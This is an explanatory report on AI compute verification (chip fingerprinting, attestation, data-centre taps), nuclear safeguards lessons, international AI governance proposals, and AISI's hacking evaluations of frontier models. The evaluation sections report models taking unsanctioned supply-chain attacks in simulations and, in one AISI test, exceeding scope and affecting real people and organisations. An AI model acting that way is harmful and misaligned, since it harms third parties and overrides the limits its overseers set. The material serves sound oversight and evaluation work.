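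No two chips are exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences in timing. Tee and Happel wrote a program that makes a chip's many processing units race repeatedly to increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it as the chip's fingerprint. A random number from the server, called a challenge, changes which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait, so an old answer can't be reused for a new challenge. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its answers to many challenges. The verifier would later repeat one of them and compare the answers.

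Researchers ran the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, ten times on each chip for each of two random numbers, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's records and tried to match the other two to the right chip. With a single run, they matched correctly 98.8% of the time. With the better of two runs, every match was correct, although the margin of error extends down to 98.5%.

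So the program can tell two dozen honest chips apart, but it can't yet locate one. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and if that time varied by 1%, the 29 milliseconds of uncertainty could hide 2,900 km of distance. An attacker who found a way to run the program faster could also use the time saved to hide distance. A usable version needs a computation that is much shorter or has much steadier timing, tests on thousands of chips, and evidence that a fingerprint survives transport, heat and age. No one has shown that an attacker couldn't simulate a chip well enough to forge its answers, either. Tee and Happel expect that settling this question will take several rounds of attack and repair, and say the manufacturers' private knowledge of their chips would help a great deal.

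Even a perfect location check would not show regulators who is using a chip or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also questions whether tracking can work at scale, though Nvidia's software is now some evidence that it can. The first objection holds, and it matters more since US rules began to restrict remote access as well as shipments.

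### Attestation and records of what chips computed

A verifier needs evidence from a chip, or from something attached to it, to learn what the chip is doing. Features of a chip or server that help to check or enforce a rule are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. The most widespread is attestation, in which a device produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes Nvidia's version, which relies on an identity fused into the hardware and signed measurements of the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. A verifier learns that the chip is genuine and has approved firmware and settings, but not which model it has been training. The verifier also has to trust Nvidia's keys, which a rival government may well refuse to do.

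Attestation is more useful when combined with confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how a developer and an evaluator could use it to test a secret model with secret questions. Both sides inspect the testing program. The developer then supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and each receives only the final score. The board considers this already possible for some purposes, though probably not secure against every attack a state could mount.

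Training is harder to check because it goes on for months across thousands of chips. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model) proposed an influential scheme. Each chip would occasionally store a hash of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer for the run that produced each stored hash. They would then repeat short stretches of that run to check that the record was genuine. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, because otherwise a developer could do forbidden training on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

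If 1% of chips hold evidence of a violation, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Each randomly chosen chip has a 0.99 chance of showing no evidence, so the chance that all 300 show none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. When the total number of chips is large, it hardly affects the sample size needed, so 300 is enough for a site with 20,000 chips and for a country with a million.

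But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a serious training run. If the violator used only 1,000 of the million, the same sample would succeed just 26% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 inspections. The formula also assumes that:

- the list of chips is complete
- the prover can't predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose
- an inspection never misses a violation on a chip that has one.

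If inspections caught only half of the violations they came across, the 95% would fall to 78%.

False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose inspectors used a test that wrongly flagged 1.2% of compliant chips, the rate at which Tee and Happel's single runs failed to match. Among 300 compliant chips, they should expect three or four false alarms, with a 97% chance of at least one. Two governments would then be arguing over an accusation caused by noise. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by repeating the test on each flagged chip, provided the errors are random and don't recur on the same chips.

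Repeating the computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, even with the same program and data, because thousands of units on AI chips add numbers in varying order and round them differently. A verifier has to tolerate small differences so that honest provers don't fail, but a dishonest prover can try to hide something within that tolerance. The problems Baker and colleagues analyse include controlling this variation and detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

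The most ambitious hardware proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is a three-part study of it written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a sealed, tamper-proof box that would hold each powerful chip and a small processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data. This processor could count the chip's operations, prove the total to others without revealing the work, and stop the chip at an agreed limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers versions that manufacturers would build into new chips and versions that engineers could add to existing ones.

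FlexHEGs are attractive for enforcement because they can stop a chip, but whoever controls the supervisors could also shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. FlexHEGs are still only a concept, and experts disagree widely about how feasible this kind of hardware is. The estimates the UN board heard ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

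### Monitoring a data centre from outside the chips

A verifier that doesn't trust the chips in a data centre can instead monitor the data going in and out. The most detailed recent design is *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It proposes placing a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to hash everything that passes. The verifier would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The verifier could later select some of the traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, where computers would rerun the computation and compare the results without revealing the contents to anyone.

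The design has to assure the verifier that the operator isn't hiding messages in the traffic, and assure the operator that the device isn't leaking the operator's secrets to the verifier. A single processor could do both only if both sides trusted it, and neither can be sure that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Cankaya and colleagues instead use a passive optical splitter, a component with no processor that sends a copy of the light down a second fibre. The splitter lets the operator see every bit sent to the verifier and confirm that the data consists only of hashes.

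Internet traffic needs random numbers for security, but whoever chooses them could use them to carry a message. In the proposed device, each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and then both reveal their numbers, so neither controls the result.

The operator's main burden would be storage, because it must keep the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires. A link of 100 gigabits a second, which is typical for a data centre, carries about 1.1 petabytes a day at full load, and a large site has many links. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but only if inspectors could rule out other cables, radio links and hidden exits. It wouldn't stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring to others. Their paper only describes a design, but they think a small team of engineers could build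 a demonstration in a few months.

Power meters give rougher evidence. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that draw 700 watts each at full load, and its meters show 7 megawatts around the clock. If the declared work should need only 5 megawatts, about 2,900 chips' worth of electricity is unexplained. An operator could avoid suspicion by exaggerating how much power its declared work needs, so the verifier has to know how efficiently a competent engineer would run that work. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling as an open problem. The UN board mentions meters that could detect tampering and report remotely, and neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together for their most sensitive checks.

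Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. All three have long precedents, including in nuclear inspection, and a country could start using them with little preparation. The layers that rely on chips, network taps and sensors will probably remain possible to evade until the research advances. It is uncertain how well the layers that rely on people would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret training run on thousands of chips would probably need quite a few employees.

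### The people who do this work and who pays them

Verification draws on three disciplines that few people combine. Hardware security specialists design enclosures and look for ways to extract keys. Cryptographers write protocols for two hostile parties to exchange hashes or random numbers. Machine-learning engineers know how a training run is spread over thousands of chips, why a rerun differs from the original, and how much power the run should use. A specialist in one discipline usually needs to know enough about the others to see where a design would fail. For example, a cryptographer might assume that a rerun will match the original exactly, and a machine-learning engineer could easily overlook physical tampering with the hardware.

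The teams are small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in Time magazine, describes "a small group of engineers". Cankaya's paper has five authors, whose affiliations include MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers), the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, the nonprofit SaferAI and a German university. Wayne Tee did the fingerprinting work with Jonathan Happel of TamperSec while on a fellowship at Pivotal Research. A newcomer can evidently produce a useful prototype with one experienced partner and some rented chips.

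Most of the traceable funding comes from public research agencies, fellowships and philanthropy. ARIA commissioned the flexHEG study, and Baker and colleagues name government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as possible funders of further work. Amodo Design, a British hardware company whose clients include governments and philanthropists, was recruiting for "a wide range of roles" in Sheffield and London, according to its advertisement *AI Verification*. Its existing staff are mechanical, electronic, firmware and software engineers.

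Much of the verification work published in 2025 and early 2026 consists of surveys and designs, and a researcher could spend years on threat models without working on hardware. The next steps are mostly engineering, such as building network taps and sealed enclosures, running them in a working data centre for a month, and giving them to people who will try to break them. Some problems, such as checking a workload from network traffic, still need research. Baker and colleagues also list organisational tasks, such as pilot programmes and funding, that require neither engineering nor research.

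Company jobs are closer to ordinary product work. Nvidia's engineers have to keep location software running across a hundred thousand chips that belong to other companies, and Nvidia is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. GeoComply, which sells location checks, promotes the timed-signal method for AI chips in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report with ASF. A vendor's report is weak evidence that the method works, but it shows that a second company sees a market. Policy researchers also contribute, including Avellar, who co-wrote *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to methods that officials could put in place within about a year.

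### The risk that no agreement uses it

Somebody may spend five years working on data-centre taps without any two governments ever signing a treaty that calls for them. The UN board expects significant resistance to the devices because operators could see them as spying and governments could see them as a security threat.

Supporters answer that the tools would make a treaty more likely. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. With working tools, data centres could run again for permitted uses, so governments would give up less under a treaty and be more likely to accept it. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) makes the related case that arms control for AI will fail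 without the means to check commitments. Both arguments are plausible and hard to test. Better tools won't persuade governments that want no limits on AI, so this research would matter mainly where governments are willing to accept limits but afraid that the other side will cheat.

The work also has uses that don't depend on a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that if officials could verify how buyers use exported chips, they might replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules, which would give chip companies a commercial reason to cooperate. Better hardware security also protects model weights from theft, and the UN board notes how much the two kinds of work overlap. Demand without a treaty varies by technology. Nvidia already uses location checks, and Congress has considered a bill to require them. Tamper-proof enclosures and confidential computing would sell to any company that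 needs to protect secrets. A device that proves to a foreign government that a data centre has done no undeclared work has hardly any other customers, so the jobs of the engineers who build it depend most on an agreement being reached.

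## Applying arms control and nuclear safeguards experience to AI

Governments have been checking each other's nuclear promises for more than fifty years, mostly through two professions. Arms controllers negotiate and verify limits between nuclear-armed states, mainly the United States and Russia. Safeguards inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from power stations and laboratories to make such weapons.

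*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) examines how much of this experience would help with rules on training AI models, provided the training needs large numbers of specialised chips. Baker is optimistic, but only if engineers first develop private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and governments set up a modest inspection system that they can tighten later. The remaining difficulties would then be ones that nuclear negotiators have already managed.

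### Deciding what to count

Nuclear safeguards start from the "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of how much material a state would need for one weapon. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors aim to detect a missing significant quantity before anyone could make a weapon from it, usually within one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90–95% chance of detection. Critics whom Baker cites think the amounts are two to eight times too high and the deadlines too long for modern enrichment plants.

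An AI treaty would need the same three numbers. Suppose it banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and each chip achieved 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A violator would need about 7,900 chips for a year, or 96,000 for a month. If a country had a million chips and each kept a reliable log of its work, inspectors could examine 23 random chips a month and have roughly a 90% chance of catching either run. They would get only one monthly sample during the shorter run, but it would use so many chips that the sample would probably include one.

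These numbers would soon be out of date as algorithms improved, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If the number of chips needed for the year-long run fell threefold a year, it would be only about 98 after four years. Inspectors would then have to examine nearly 2,000 chips a month to have the same chance of catching the run.

Inspectors can't count models the way they count plutonium or chips, because copies cost almost nothing. They would therefore need to detect a forbidden training run before it finished, since afterwards even a perfect inventory of chips would not show where the model had been copied.

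Civilian and forbidden uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology. An operator has to rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel before using them to make weapons material, and an inspector may notice the change. An AI developer can use the same chips in the same racks for a permitted model and a forbidden one. An AI inspector therefore has to find out what the chips computed, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

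### Declarations and inspections

Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear facilities and the material in them, and inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they find. Many of their methods are simple, such as counting containers and tipping cans to test their weight. They make quick, rough checks of many containers to detect large amounts missing from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to detect small amounts missing from many.

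Declarations are useful even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The barite deliveries stopped after Israel bombed a building that the agency later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare a data centre's declared chips with its purchases and electricity use.

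The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a simple form of declaration for AI, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. A cloud provider would check for that notification before supplying the computing power. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

Nuclear inspection is fairly cheap. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, according to Baker. An undated IAEA bulletin lists about 870 staff in its safeguards department, including a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly work on site. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a figure of 350, which may come from a different year or definition. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.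 Dividing the 2022 budget by the number of activities in 2024 gives roughly $50,000 per activity, including the laboratories and analysts behind it.

Inspecting data centres might not cost much more than inspecting nuclear plants. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which had leading AI chips. To estimate the disruption, he assumes that a violation takes 10,000 chips for a year and that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. A 90% chance of detection would then mean losing about 0.006% of the year's computing. By comparison, he assumes that a nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, or about 0.5%. Even if algorithms improved until 100 chips were enough for a violation, the loss of computing would rise only to about 0.6%. The estimate also depends on a weaker assumption, that inspectors can tell what a chip has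 been doing by examining it.

The worst failure of nuclear safeguards involved undeclared sites. The original agreements covered only declared facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors visited. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA and many states then agreed Additional Protocols, under which inspectors can ask to visit almost any location and wipe surfaces for uranium particles. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of those particles. Inspectors looking for a secret data centre would probably depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, as the IAEA already does for secret nuclear plants.

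### Seeing enough without seeing secrets

Managed access lets a host limit what inspectors see while still allowing them to check what they came to check. Under START I, a 1991 US–Soviet treaty, hosts escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and checked their equipment. Inspectors could test that equipment against known samples for sabotage by the host. Under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, hosts opened the front of a missile and draped a soft cover over the warheads so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

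Much of this would work in a data centre. A host could cover screens and cabling, walk the inspectors to chips they had picked at random, and let them read the serial numbers. Perimeter monitoring would be harder to copy. At three missile factories, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and, without entering the plant, checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. A check like that would miss a model's weights, which can leave through a cable or on a drive in somebody's pocket. The negotiators of New START dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

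Sometimes the measurement itself is secret. The radiation from a warhead, for example, can reveal how it is built. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes such a measurement, compares it with an agreed value and shows only a green or a red light. The host worries that the device secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector worries that it will show green whatever it measures. Both need to examine its design and test it on objects they understand.

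They also have to fix the agreed value in advance. If the inspector could choose a new value after each answer, 20 answers would narrow the measurement to about one part in a million.

The nearest AI equivalent is a test run inside confidential computing hardware that releases only the model's score. A score reveals more than a coloured light, so the parties would also have to limit how many tests the evaluator could run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that several countries would need to jointly audit the hardware and software before rivals could trust that neither contained a back door.

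Remote monitoring saves inspectors from counting everything again. The IAEA seals containers and films them, and if nobody has touched a container since the last count, that count is still valid. Inspectors could seal chips in storage in the same way. But filming a working chip shows only that it is still there, so verification researchers are developing logs and network taps to check how it is used.

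All these methods depend on access. In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that its goal was to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). By June 2026 it had gone almost a year without access to the sites attacked in June 2025, and its director general acknowledged that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there (IAEA, 2026). The Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna noted with "grave concern" that the agency could draw no conclusion about Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

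### Negotiating what counts as a violation

Arms controllers spend much of their time on definitions. START I had complicated rules about how many warheads each type of missile counted as carrying. New START replaced them with simpler rules, and inspectors counted the actual warheads on missiles. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to make similar choices, such as whether a broken chip in storage counts towards a limit, or whether two training runs count as one if the developer later merges the models.

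The burden of proof matters as much as the definition. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without proving that it is building a bomb. Being unable to verify that the state is complying is enough, and the agency has reported states for refusing an inspection. In practice it seems to reserve reporting for serious cases with clear evidence, and many cases stay open for a long time. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Other governments decide how to respond to a violation, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties.

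People negotiating an AI treaty could borrow drafting habits from arms control and nuclear safeguards, such as making refusal of access a breach in itself and putting technical details where officials can change them without a new treaty. The IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, while changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. If an AI treaty put its FLOP limit in the main text, the limit would probably be obsolete before the parties could amend it.

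Some clauses in arms control treaties have no technical purpose. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, wrote that the treaty no longer needed an exchange of missile-test data for verification. The treaty still included the exchange, partly because some senators were attached to the idea. A specialist who advises on an AI treaty can expect a few clauses like this.

### How far the analogy holds

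Baker's best evidence is that the strongest widely used system for each of the three main kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This evidence is limited, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems, and nobody can know how many went unnoticed. The Additional Protocols in particular are almost untested against a secret weapons programme.

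The strong verification systems also began as weak ones. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. The first US–Soviet limits relied on satellites because the Soviet side rejected inspections as a cover for espionage, and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles introduced inspections. Baker concludes that an incomplete verification system for AI would be worth having if governments could expand it quickly after a shock. Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon was such a shock, but it is dangerous to wait for one before improving a treaty.

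This history may not apply to AI. Nuclear negotiators had seen what the weapons could do, whereas some of the AI risks were speculative when Baker wrote. Inspectors could measure uranium with instruments that already existed. According to the 2025 working paper led by RAND, of which Baker was the first author, many of the technologies for checking AI were missing or untested, so his first condition has yet to be met. The lack of proven technology seems a more serious objection than cost or secrecy, because states have repeatedly accepted nuclear verification despite both.

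AI is easier to monitor than nuclear material in one respect. Uranium sources and nuclear plants are spread across many countries, but one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Inspectors who recorded every chip as it left the factory would have a far better starting inventory than the IAEA had for uranium.

### People who work across the two fields

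Baker, then at Stanford, wrote his study mainly as an independent contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He learned the nuclear side of the subject largely from treaty texts and a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government lab. He also got feedback from John Carlson, a safeguards specialist who had written for the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office on detecting undeclared nuclear activities, which suggests that specialists can contribute to AI verification without changing jobs.

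Some safeguards jobs would transfer better than others. The IAEA's *Job Description* (2025) for an inspector also describes the department's other staff, who design inspection methods, maintain equipment, analyse samples, evaluate information about states and run computer systems. By the bulletin's figures, about two-thirds of the staff are outside the core group of inspectors. Someone who designs inspection methods or looks for inconsistencies in a state's declarations could do similar work on AI after learning how developers spread a training run over thousands of chips and what can be proved from a chip's log. A chemist who measures uranium particles would have to retrain almost completely.

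No international AI inspectorate exists yet, so people with arms control or safeguards experience are most likely to find AI work at think tanks such as RAND, national laboratories that already work on safeguards, AI companies' policy teams and the foreign ministries that would negotiate a treaty. A ministry will probably value negotiating experience more than a laboratory would.

### Proposals for an international body

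In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a joint appeal for international control of frontier AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Commission. They want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. They also want mandatory tests before release and shared reports of serious incidents. The commitment is only to explore, and neither the United States nor China signed, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) emphasises.

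Britain wasn't on the original list of signatories and has its own plan. It will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would have four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain is offering other countries the institute's expertise.

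OpenAI supports a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by 2027. According to the same article, an agreement President Trump reached with technology executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

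*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The nuclear precedent supports this, since the two states with the largest arsenals limited them through treaties with each other. Countries outside the two leading AI powers can meanwhile fund standards, tests and prototypes. The British plan and the Finnish–Norwegian call both include independent checks on developers, so they are likely to create jobs in model testing well before inspectors are needed to count chips.

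## Testing AI models for governments

Governments employ people to test AI models. Britain set up AISI in 2023, and within about two years it had studied the abilities of more than 30 advanced systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Testers spend much of their time deciding what to test and working out what the results mean.

### From a minister's question to a task

Suppose a minister asks whether a new model will help criminals break into British companies. Nobody can test that directly, so the tester first writes a threat model, which describes who would attack, what they already have and which part of the attack the AI would supply. If the attacker is a beginner who gives the model a target and waits, the tester can let the model work alone and see how far it gets. That test isn't enough if the attacker is an experienced gang that wants to work faster, because a model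 too weak to finish an attack alone might still save an expert a week. The tester then needs a slower and more expensive experiment, in which one group attempts an attack with the model and another attempts it without.

Testers also look for behaviour that nobody requested. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the target relies on.

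AISI uses two main kinds of hacking task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. In a cyber range, a simulated network built by experts, the model has to carry out an attack from first access to final goal. Testers can run hundreds of short challenges, but a model that can do every step separately may fail to combine them into a full attack. Ranges test the whole sequence, but they take months to build, so there are few of them.

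Both kinds need a result that a computer can check, and a spread of difficulty. The tasks should also be new, because published solutions end up in training data. Ideally, a human expert attempts each one first, to show that it is possible and give officials a comparison. For example, Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes on a task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

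The tester also has to negotiate access to the model. The public version refuses many hacking requests, so a low score could reflect either weak ability or strong safeguards. AISI therefore tests some models with the safeguards off. These results matter even if the public never gets that version, because attackers sometimes find ways around safeguards and models with downloadable weights tend to catch up with the leading models. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found downloadable models 6 to 10 months behind the leaders, and it later measured a narrower gap.

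### Drawing out what a model can do

Testers have to give a model good instructions, suitable tools and time, as an attacker would. That includes setting a budget of tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure how much a model reads and writes. A score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a badly prepared test makes the risk look lower to officials than it is.

AISI's own figures show how much the token budget can matter. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means the time a human expert would need. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every 8 months. The February estimate assumed at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. *AI models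 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network using a median of 73.1 million tokens, which is about 29 times that limit. A tester who had stopped each run at 2.5 million tokens would probably have recorded only failures.

The number of attempts matters too. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Both figures are correct, and which one belongs in the briefing depends on whether a failed attempt would alert the victim.

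### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the replies it got. Testers read transcripts because a score can be too low or too high. The model may have failed because a tool was broken, or succeeded because somebody left the answer in a file. Even if only a tenth of those 73 million tokens were new text, one person would need about 365 hours to read a single run, so testers use software to find suspicious passages and read those closely.

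An AISI test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, shows why a score isn't enough. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A program that only checked for the flag would have missed this. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. AISI published an incident report in August 2026 and no longer leaves internet access on as standard. In October it described further security changes to its tests and the work that remained. Testers therefore need some of the habits of a laboratory safety officer as well as those of a researcher.

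### How certain a score is

A model that solves 70 of 100 tasks has an estimated success rate of 70%, but another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 100, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 61% and 79%. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to 4.5 points. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, because *n* is under a square root.

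The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten tasks run ten times each also give 100 results, but the model may solve some of them every time and fail the others every time. In that extreme case there are only ten independent observations, and the margin is 28 points. Repeating a task measures how reliably the model solves it, but only adding more tasks can show how well the model does in general.

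Small differences between models deserve the same suspicion. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. If each model had attempted a separate set of 100 independent tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 13 points, and shrinking it to the size of the gap would take about 2,000 tasks per model. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this margin, because neither can get an easier set by luck. A careful briefer would probably describe the two models as about equal on this test.

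When a model succeeds every time, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the lowest success rate that could plausibly have produced the result. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so 12 successes out of 12 are good evidence of a rate above roughly 78% but weak evidence of one above 95%.

Long test runs cost money, so testers have to decide where extra precision is worth the expense. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Stopping as soon as the score looks impressive would bias the result.

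### AISI's hardest network

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the two models that solved it found routes nobody had planted.

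The Zero Energy range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers belong to three separately administered groups, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run automatic protection. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review its security design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months.

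Each model started on a separate machine connected to the network, with no account on the network's Windows systems. It had to gain control of the research computers by recovering the hash of the chief administrator's password. The model received this objective but no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
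| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

The count covers only completed runs, which is reasonable if the others stopped because of a computer fault. If a run stopped because the model was stuck, it should count as a failure. One such failure would change GPT-6 Astra's record from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12, or 92%, which would hardly affect the conclusion.

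The test conditions affect it much more. The safeguards were off, so the result shows what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get them to do. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system was responding to alerts. A real team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, which had little reason to avoid detection in the test. Defenders might only have slowed it down, or they might have removed it from the network in the first hour.

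A setup error in the network's router also let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test therefore shows what the models could do from a partly privileged position, but not that they could have got in from outside. A real attacker might reach a similar position by tricking an employee.

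Zorz lists further limits. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they worked badly on simulated machines. The software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, but it may have been harder to attack than many real networks because it had no real users or neglected old equipment. AISI thinks that larger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve the models' results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

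With all this in mind, a tester might write for an official:

> With safeguards off, both models can reliably take over a small, well-secured Windows network without human help, for a few hundred dollars. They had some inside access and faced no active defenders, so it remains unknown whether an alert security team would stop them. Organisations should not rely on careful configuration alone.

These results are enough to act on, but not to estimate how many companies will suffer attacks next year. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, and AISI said the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models' hacking ability.

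On AISI's range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found a large but less absolute difference on challenges using real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard set than on the medium one, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or the sets are small. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, so that category can still be used to measure the next generation.

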